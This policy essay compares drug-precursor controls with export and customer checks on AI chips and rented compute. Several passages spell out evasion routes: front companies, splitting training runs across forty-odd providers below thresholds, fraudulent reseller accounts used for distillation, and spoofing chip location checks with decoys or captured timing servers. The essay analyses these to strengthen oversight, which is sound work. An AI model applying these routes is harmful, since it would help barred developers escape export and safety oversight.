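The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of enquiries that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, which is mildly encouraging. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because they searched for agents differently the second time and some of the original firms had closed. Still, the figures make a large improvement seem unlikely.

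One possible reason is that governments had focused on public registers of owners, which often accept whatever a company files. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven".

The same researchers also approached banks, which are larger and much more heavily regulated than formation agents. They set up real companies with different risk profiles and asked for corporate accounts. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, report that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), reports that it also made no significant difference whether the companies described recent business of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. The researchers suspect that large organisations answer new customers from a script,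 so the people who send the replies never really weigh the risk.

### From an email to a contract for a cluster

The percentages probably don't apply to a provider negotiating a contract worth many millions. A formation agent sells a product for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and the researchers estimated that answering their email took three to five minutes. A provider renting out thousands of chips will spend weeks on the contract, and its lawyers and credit department will want documents whether or not any rule requires them. It is very unlikely that 22 per cent of such providers would ask for none.

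The bank study is a closer comparison, because its companies claimed up to $30 million of business and the banks had legal duties to judge risk. But it still tested only opening enquiries by email. A contract for a large cluster is unusual enough that senior people will review it, so it should get more than a scripted response. However, the alleged conduct of Super Micro's co-founder suggests that when a customer is valuable, some senior people may want problems overlooked.

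The experiment also didn't test how often someone with a good forgery or a hired stand-in could satisfy an agent who required proper documents. The researchers asked which documents an agent would require, then withdrew without buying a company or submitting false papers. Their figures therefore show only how often agents failed to require proper documents. For a developer with a large budget, the success rate of forgeries and stand-ins matters more.

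Doubt about the provider's evidence does carry over from drug precursors to AI computing. A Delaware certificate shows that a company exists, not who owns it. If the agent never asked who was behind the company, neither the provider nor the police can find out from the agent later, so the provider has to establish the owner's identity itself.

### American ownership records

In their submission, Heim and Egan recommended that providers collect details of customers' beneficial owners. They argued that the burden would be small because companies would soon have to report the same details to the US government. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required about 32 million companies to file such reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024.

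Courts blocked the rule for a time, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies from it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but they need not name their American owners.

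The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Hong Kong company that registers to do business in New York has to report its Chinese owners to FinCEN, but the same owners could form a new company in Delaware and report nothing. An American shell company is therefore now better than a foreign one for renting computing without revealing a foreign owner.

The practical loss is smaller than the figure of 32 million suggests, because a determined front would have filed a false name in Washington. Fronts did this in the British register when nobody verified the entries. But an investigator could have compared the filing with what the customer told its provider, and a contradiction would have been useful evidence.

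Banks must still collect ownership details when a company opens an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule as well. A compute provider could insist on payment from an account in the customer's own name at a regulated bank, so that at least one other institution has asked who owns the company. Given the results of the bank experiment, the provider would be unwise to treat the bank's check as more than a supplement to its own.

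### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

There is more evidence about false identities among people who buy answers from AI models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It alleges that the developers used the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

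According to Anthropic, the developers gained access through proxy services that resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. By the company's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look odd for a busy programmer. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters used most.

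The checks at sign-up evidently did not stop these accounts, and Anthropic identified the customers later from their behavior. Groups of accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic says that internet addresses and other request data led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while the campaign was still under way.

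These remain one company's allegations against its competitors, and Anthropic has long supported the export controls that it says the campaigns undermine. Its post describes the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. The post also covers only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

If this description is broadly right, resellers are a concern, but hiding a training run would be harder than the case suggests. An account for using a model costs little, and a developer can collect answers from thousands of accounts and combine them afterwards. A large training run normally needs thousands of chips on a fast shared network, so the customer has to get a cluster from a provider. Losing that cluster would stop the work, while losing one of 24,000 accounts would only be a nuisance. The methods used to identify who is behind the accounts would probably transfer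 to computing better than the methods used to evade detection. A compute provider also has payment records and login data, and it has far fewer customers to examine.

### Are large customers too conspicuous to hide?

Heim and Egan relied on this difference in scale. They calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, which would cost at least $350 million to rent. They wrote that fewer than a dozen organisations in the world trained models on that scale in 2023. Even a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for them. They concluded that providers would "likely notice any such large training runs".

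A provider would surely notice a large training run. The provider of a purpose-built cluster knows even earlier, from the day it signs the contract, that it has a large customer. But it may not know whether that customer is working for somebody else.

The argument is also weaker at the scale where the law now applies, which under the remote-access rule starts at about 760 H200s. Renting 760 chips for 90 days would cost about $8 million at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed for the H100. Many companies could plausibly sign a contract of that size, and a provider would have little reason to remember any one of them.

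A newly formed shell company would not work as a disguise for the largest rentals, because no provider would build a $350 million cluster for a company without engineers, a history or visible funding. A real company acting as a front is the more serious possibility. The simplest fronts can be set up by hiring a nominee, someone who agrees to appear as a company's director or shareholder on another person's behalf. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, examines how nominee arrangements hide the people who control shell companies. A substantial business can also front for someone else, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

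Besides a name and a warehouse, a front for a training run would need engineers who could discuss the model they were supposedly training, because providers and large developers work closely together on cluster design. It would also have to explain where its money came from. A Southeast Asian telephone company that suddenly wanted 48,000 chips would attract questions, much as the African ephedrine orders did.

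A genuine AI company could answer all these questions. Suppose it needs 30,000 chips, rents 40,000 and lets a barred developer use the rest. Its owners, engineers and funding are all real, and it can describe its own project truthfully without mentioning the quarter of the chips that the developer uses. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because the customer is who it says it is.

To find the hidden user, the provider would have to compare how much computing the company uses with how much it appears to need. If the company uses far more than its published models, paying customers and research staff can account for, it should have to explain the difference. Groups of users who never share files or staff would be another warning sign. Neither sign would prove that someone else is using the computing, since AI companies keep much of their research secret and some expensive training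 runs fail. The provider could then ask to interview the people running the unexplained work and to see who pays them.

Such an investigation would be far too expensive to run on every customer who rents 760 chips. The argument from size is strongest for the few dozen customers who each spend hundreds of millions of dollars, because investigating them would cost very little compared with what they spend. A front on that scale would also need many people to keep quiet for months. Informants reported two smaller schemes in the chip trade, the New Jersey warehouse and the Thai orders.

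## Can a large training run be split into orders too small to notice?

A developer that would attract attention by renting 32,000 chips from one provider could rent about 750 from each of forty-odd providers. Methamphetamine makers split their purchases of cold medicine in this way for years, a tactic known as structuring. It suited them because forty boxes make the same amount of the drug whether they come from one pharmacy or forty. Chips spread across forty data centres are less useful for training than the same chips in one building, although better training methods have narrowed the gap since 2024.

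### Retail limits on pseudoephedrine

The 2006 federal law limited each American customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month. Shops had to keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check each buyer's identity and record the sale. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Drug Control* (2013) that police reports of methamphetamine laboratories and their dump sites fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then more than doubled by 2010.

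Officials gave two main reasons for the rebound. Users had learned a simpler production method that needed less pseudoephedrine, and organisers had taken up "smurfing", which means recruiting many people to each buy the legal maximum and then pooling the purchases. The recruits included students, pensioners and homeless people. A box that cost $7 or less resold for $30 to $100.

A paper logbook can't show a pharmacist what a customer bought in the next town. By the end of 2012, nineteen states had electronic logs that checked each purchase against the customer's earlier ones and sent the shop an alert to refuse any sale over the limit. Seventeen of those states shared one system, which the medicine's manufacturers paid for. In 2011 it blocked the sale of about 484,000 boxes in eleven states, while shops sold about 16 million.

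The logs enforced the limit on each name, but the number of reported laboratories kept rising. Between 2007 and 2011, it rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee, the three states that had used electronic logs longest. The rise might have been steeper without the logs, since the simpler production method was spreading at the same time.

A ring in Tennessee evaded a purchase log almost entirely by spreading its orders across false identities. At least eight people used more than 70 identities to buy 664 grams of precursor over nine months, and the system blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Each identity bought an average of roughly one month's allowance over the whole period, so no name stood out. Police found the ring through a routine traffic stop.

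Some police officers in Indiana and Tennessee preferred their older systems, which recorded purchases over the limit without blocking them, because each one gave police a name and grounds for a search warrant. Once the system refused such sales, smurfs stayed under the limit, and their purchases looked like those of people with colds. Similar behavior would make it hard to interpret *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a Western Australian study which found that pharmacies refused fewer sales after recording became compulsory. The researchers suggest that the log may have deterred illicit buyers, but refusals would also have fallen if those buyers had learned to stay within the rules.

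Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription. Mississippi's reported laboratories fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In GAO's statistical model, Oregon's rate fell by more than 90 per cent after adjusting for other factors. However, the number of laboratories also fell by 76 to 94 per cent in the states around Oregon, which had no such law, and two academic studies from 2012 disagreed with GAO's finding. The prescription rule probably helped, because it is harder to recruit another buyer with a prescription than one with a driving licence.

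It also pushed buyers across state lines. In less than a year, people with Oregon identity documents made over 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states. People with Mississippi documents made more than 172,000 over a longer period. Some of these buyers surely wanted the medicine for colds, but whenever Oregon police could trace a laboratory's pseudoephedrine, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama eventually restricted sales to such out-of-state buyers.

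### How much training fits under the limit

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 has a published limit too: 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group of them. Figures from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis imply that Nvidia's H100 performs about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H200's. The rest is arithmetic, rounding the H100's speed to 10¹⁵ and assuming that the chips achieve 40 per cent of it:

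chips under the limit = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

operations in 90 days = 760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

allotments for a run of 10²⁶ operations = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.4 × 10²⁴) ≈ 42

A newer, faster chip hardly changes the answer. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so only 333 fit under the limit. In 90 days they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as the H100s apart from rounding.

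The B300 is an exception. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that this chip is three times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit. Its highest TPP is therefore its 4-bit TPP, which is 1.5 times its 8-bit TPP. IFP thought in December 2025 that most training did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. A developer training at higher precision would get a third less work out of an allotment of B300s.

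An allotment of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, may not fill one of Nvidia's standard racks. A guide from the company IntuitionLabs lists the chip's speed as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If BIS rates it at that speed, its TPP is 200,000 and the limit is 60 chips, while the rack holds 72.

Other assumptions matter more than the choice of chip:

| Change to the H100 example | Operations per allotment | Allotments to match a 10²⁶ run |
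|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 42 |
| The run lasts a year | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, twice as fast | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 |
| Chips achieve 21.5 per cent of full speed | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 79 |
| Training methods become twice as efficient | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 21 |

Under a limit on computing speed, a developer can perform many more operations by training for longer. One allotment of H100s would take about thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's notification threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Few commercial developers would wait even thirteen months, but a state-backed one might.

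The figure of 21.5 per cent comes from a real run. Marin, an open research project, began training a model in September 2026 with 535 billion parameters (another word for weights), according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters, here 23 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and Marin planned to use 18 trillion tokens:

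6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is almost exactly one allotment running for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the engineers achieved 21.5 per cent, so they would have needed two allotments for 90 days, or one for six months. The 40 per cent in the worked example may be too high.

Marin also shows how better methods weaken a fixed threshold. An older design that used all 535 billion parameters for every token would have needed 23 times as many operations. It would probably also have been a better model, so the true gain is less than 23-fold, though still large. If methods became twice as efficient every year, one allotment would do in three years' time what takes eight allotments today. A limit left at 12 million TPP would therefore become looser as methods improved.

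### Why forty clusters are not one large cluster

Smurfs can buy tablets separately and combine them later, but chips in separate buildings have to keep updating the same model throughout training. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different data, calculates how the model's weights should change, and averages its result with those of the other groups before the next step. A slow connection therefore leaves all the chips waiting.

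In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues put the links between servers in a data centre at tens of gigabytes per second and ordinary internet connections at hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times slower. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI works out an extreme case, in which a 671-billion-parameter model trains over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data takes about eight days and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take roughly 5,000 years.

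Researchers get round this mainly by making the sites talk less. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a while. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

new shared model = old shared model − step size × average of (old shared model − each site's copy)

With a step size of 1, the new model is the average of the copies. In the original experiments, the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions also compress what the sites send.

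*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented large run of this kind. About twenty participants, most with eight B200s each, trained the model of the same name over ordinary internet connections. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the figure was 82.1 per cent for a model a seventh of the size.

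Others split the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers. This lets people with small machines join, but the machines have to exchange data constantly. The operation totals in the table use the same rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run (2026) | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Total operations | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 participants, 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
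| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a centralised H100 run |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 older chips in five US data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but it is a trial of the technique, not a finished model. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped after about two days because of the cost, having used a thousandth as much data as Covenant-72B. Much the same caution applies to DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter test from 2025 described in the newsletter Import AI (2025). A large parameter count shows that the parts can communicate, but it is little evidence that anyone could afford to finish the training.

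The efficiency figures also measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5 per cent accounts only for time lost to waiting, and not for the possibility that averaging separately trained copies produces a worse model for the same work. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 sites would divide it by six, which implies a penalty of about N^0.195 for N sites. With 42 sites the penalty is about 2.1. A developer could make up for it by adding sites, but each addition raises the penalty slightly, so the run would need about 105 allotments instead of 42.

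That estimate may be too high for a developer renting good clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between data centres. In a simulation with eight data centres, their method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In real training runs, models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, though its quality tests went only up to 9 billion parameters.

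So a run of 10²⁶ operations across forty rented clusters looks technically possible, but it would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B, and none of these projects has come close. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that internet-based runs were growing about twenty-fold a year, against five-fold for frontier training, but doubted they would catch up this decade. It mostly doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips, which a rich developer with rental contracts would have less trouble doing.

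The Covenant-72B training run would not have needed to be split into smaller orders. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have a combined 5.8 million TPP, less than half of what the US rule allows in a single data centre.

### Who can add up the orders

Training across sites has a legal disadvantage that pooling medicine doesn't. Forty clusters that exchange data for one run may count as "linked data centers" under the November rule, a term that Morrison Foerster says can include sites joined only by digital links. The 12 million limit would then apply to all forty together. It's less clear that the rule covers clusters in unconnected companies' buildings whose only link is software the customer installed.

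To notice a split training run, a provider can add up what a customer rents at its own sites, and it may see regular traffic leaving the cluster, which is unusual for training. But it can't see the customer's contracts with other providers. Pharmacists with paper logbooks couldn't see purchases at other pharmacies either, and electronic logs revealed those purchases only when a customer used one name. A developer that rented through a different company each time would evade a check that only adds up each customer's rentals, just as the Tennessee ring evaded the electronic log.

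BIS once planned to count chip purchases across sellers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced, would have let a recipient in many countries import a limited amount of computing without a licence. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per final recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, however many exporters supplied them. The recipient would have had to tell BIS on reaching the limit, and BIS would have had to receive advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. The notice threshold was more useful than the annual limit, because it would have shown BIS many purchases that were individually too small to need a licence. But the annual limit relied on recipients to report honestly, and it did not cover rented chips.

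### Who would gain from splitting

A developer barred by export controls gains the most from splitting orders. It can rent up to the limit under its own name, so it doesn't have to hide its identity for the first allotment. For much of its work, several unconnected allotments would be nearly as good as one large cluster, because answering users' requests and running small experiments are easy to divide.

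Much of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is also easy to divide. The model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Separate sites can make these attempts, and they need only an occasional new copy of the model. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 separate machines to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. The machines making the attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

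Splitting works much less well for training a frontier model from scratch. The developer would need between 42 and 105 clusters at once, and each contract would give another provider a chance to ask questions. If each of 42 providers independently had a 5 per cent chance of noticing something wrong, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one did. Losing that provider's cluster might not end the run, since training with Google's method continued after whole sites were lost. Detection would matter much more if the provider's report led investigators to the other 41.

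A developer avoiding safety oversight currently has little reason to split a training run. The EU's threshold counts the operations used to train a model wherever they took place, so splitting would only slow the run. A developer would have more reason to split under a scheme like Egan and Heim's if each provider counted only its own customers' use, because the developer could then stay below the threshold with every provider.

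Smaller runs can already produce models that were impressive a few years ago. Covenant-72B roughly matches Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023 and took a little over half as many operations to train. *ImportAI 449* (2026) said people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but called it "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and other leading models of that period took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would require eight or nine allotments used for 90 days, or two used for a year. A developer using that many operations today should get a better model, because training methods have improved.

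It is harder to say whether such a model would be dangerous, because Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not on cyberattacks or weapons. A criminal group would probably adapt someone else's model, which takes far less computing than one allotment, so it would not need to split an order. Lowering the limit enough to catch that group would mean checking a very large number of ordinary customers, just as requiring prescriptions for cold medicine inconveniences everyone with a cold.

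## Which lessons from precursor control could strengthen checks on compute?

Precursor controls have worked best when officials had information that didn't come from the buyer, such as a country's medical need or a reply from the importing government. Similar information could help chip sellers and compute providers, who can't see a customer's contracts with other companies. Chips also allow a few checks that chemicals don't, since a chip can respond to a signal and a provider can monitor it while it runs.

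### Comparing the order with the need

Estimates of lawful need have the best record against transshipment and false purposes. They exposed the African ephedrine orders and led to Unimed losing its permit. National estimates are also part of the stricter system for finished narcotics such as morphine. UN News (2026) reports that INCB found diversion of lawfully made narcotics to be "very low", but INCB is judging its own system, and the system's other strict rules may also contribute.

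For chips, the obvious measure is electricity. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a country that has imported 100,000 H100s should have about 125 megawatts of AI servers running. If it has only 40 megawatts, BIS would have reason to investigate where the other chips went.

Nvidia seems to have started something similar. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds, cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, must now list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before they get any chips. Nvidia may mainly want to ration scarce chips, but because it receives lists from many competing clouds, it could notice one customer renting from a dozen of them, which no single provider can do.

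The estimates will be rougher than those for medicines. A country's need for cold remedies changes slowly, while an AI company may legitimately need ten times as much computing as it did a year ago. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a low rating to a related check that compares a customer's declared use with its line of business. Comparing quantities should work better than comparing descriptions, but a real AI company that rents more than it needs and lets somebody else use the rest would still be hard to catch.

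### Asking a second government

Governments could adapt the pre-export notification, a remedy for brokers and invented buyers, to chips. Before a large shipment to Malaysia, for example, BIS could ask the country's trade ministry whether the buyer has a building, staff and enough power. For a large rental, the government of the provider's country could ask the customer's government who owns the customer. Few rentals are on the scale of a frontier training run, so officials could review each of those. They should treat a lack of reply as a reason to wait, which the EU's rule for chemicals does not.

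Notices between governments work only if both governments want the same thing. Nearly every state has joined the 1988 convention, and INCB counts registered users of PEN Online in 170 countries and territories. The chip controls, however, are American policy, and Singapore does not consider itself legally bound to enforce them. Authorities in 80 countries use INCB's voluntary system for chemicals outside the treaty, which gives some idea of what happens without an obligation. Between 2022 and July 2025 they sent only about 2,400 notices, compared with more than 30,000 a year through PEN Online. If governments came to agree that very large training runs were dangerous, notices about those runs might attract wider support than notices about Chinese customers.

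### Shared refusals and faster lists

A buyer refused by one seller can try another. Article 12 therefore requires traders to report suspicious orders, but INCB was still calling for "systematic reporting of suspicious transactions" in its report for 2023. UNODC's *Clearing a path forward for effective public private partnerships in drug control* adds that companies and authorities must exchange information regularly to spot such orders in time. Results from the best-measured example of information sharing, the electronic logs for cold medicine, are discouraging.

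The compute version would be a register of refused orders, run by BIS, that covered server makers, resellers and cloud providers. It would need to record directors, payment accounts and delivery addresses as well as company names, because names alone would not have connected Tommy English's two Thai orders. It would also need an appeals process and expiry dates, or one overcautious compliance officer could shut an innocent company out of the whole market.

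INCB mainly addresses slow treaty procedures through its International Special Surveillance List of chemicals that traffickers use but the treaty does not control. Besides named chemicals, the list covers common derivatives and other related chemicals that a drug maker could convert into a controlled precursor. It also recommends actions for authorities and companies. Recent additions include precursors for nitazene opioids. According to INCB, only governments can read the full list, presumably because it would also be useful to traffickers. Nobody seems to have measured how much diversion the list prevents.

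BIS already has something similar in its Entity List, which it can change without a new law. Additions can still be slow. Commerce added Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. A confidential warning to other sellers in the meantime might have helped, and it could have covered companies with the same directors or addresses, much as INCB's list covers chemically related substances. A serious drawback is that a company on a secret list can't contest the evidence and may never learn why its suppliers have stopped replying.

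### Resellers and the people who audit them

INCB advises governments to look beyond manufacturers when they form industry partnerships. Participants at one of its workshops heard that partnerships should extend beyond the chemical industry because diversion can happen at any stage of distribution, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna. INCB devoted a chapter of its 2022 report to internet companies, including the business-to-business platforms where traffickers find suppliers. It also says that in 2024 it helped several countries identify which of their industries make, use or handle relevant chemicals. It has since given governments a policy paper, *Guiding industry partnerships*, with options and tools for cooperation. INCB bases this advice on experience rather than on measurements of what partnerships achieve.

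A similar map of the chip trade would be very uneven, since Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many small, scattered resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert them. A government could require a licence to resell chips or computing above a certain amount, and make licence holders pass the end user's name up the supply chain. That would close the gap the ephedrine brokers used, at least for resellers within the government's reach.

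A complicit reseller would pass a false name up the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also propose outside audits to confirm that sellers have carried out their KYC checks. They rate both the audits and stricter checks as moderately effective. At Super Micro, an outside auditor with a duty to report to BIS might have given compliance staff some protection from a co-founder who wanted their holds lifted.

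### Inspections and random returns

Precursor control offers little evidence on end-use inspections, because buyers use chemicals up. Nuclear inspections are more relevant. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to facilities. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency then began to combine visits with everything else it knew about a country. Chip inspectors would likewise risk missing diverted chips if they only went where the buyer invited them.

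Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspections as highly effective. After the replicas in the Super Micro case, they want inspectors to confirm that machines work, check the stickers for tampering and verify the credentials of the people showing them round. Video inspections cost less, but a company could show the auditor AI-generated footage. The auditor should therefore give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

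Their most original proposal is to make the chips travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Nobody has tried this yet, but simple probability makes it attractive:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (share of chips still there)^(number of chips requested)

If a tenth of a buyer's chips have gone to China, 29 requests give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If half have gone, five requests are enough. A data centre could easily handle this many requests. Operators of one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults.

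A smuggler could fly a chip back from Shenzhen within 48 hours, so one successful return proves little. Returning chips 29 times, with the right serial number each time, would be much riskier. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Chips that answer a signal

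Location verification checks a chip's whereabouts without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − time the chip takes to respond) ÷ 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 750 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen.

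Adding a delay doesn't help a smuggler much. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that it enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. Ordinary internet connections are a bigger weakness because they are much slower than light. If the checker allows for this, someone with a fast private line can use the allowance to hide extra distance. A smuggler might also take control of a timing server, or extract the key and leave a decoy at the approved address to answer for the missing chip.

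Researchers have built a rough prototype of location verification with Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the trial used servers from Google's cloud. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the software might cost less than $1 million. James Petrie, a former Intel engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, doubted that writing the software would take Nvidia much work.

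In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to address the decoy problem without using a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. In their program, parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish forms a fingerprint. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, they matched a single fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and made no errors when they used the better of two runs.

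However, the program takes 2.9 seconds to run, far longer than the few milliseconds a signal needs. A smuggler who made the program run just 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that risk and say they still have to test whether fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes.

Nvidia says its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to a company that declines. The tool relies on chips' signed reports about themselves, which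 reportedly work only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, and the Gatekeeper chips were older than these.

All these methods need a chip that is switched on and connected, so they can't track one through a warehouse or an airport. A chip that never comes online at its declared address is a useful clue, and BIS would have had thousands of such clues in the Super Micro case if the indictment is right. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chips in a Malaysian cluster would correctly report that they were in Malaysia even if a customer was renting them through a front company.

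### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress is close to making some of this compulsory. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but on 4 December its members were still waiting for the final text.

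The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the phrase "location verification" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, quotes the wording. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. Timed signals would qualify, but so would "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that a company can prepare for a periodic inspection, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that Rehman is right about inspections.

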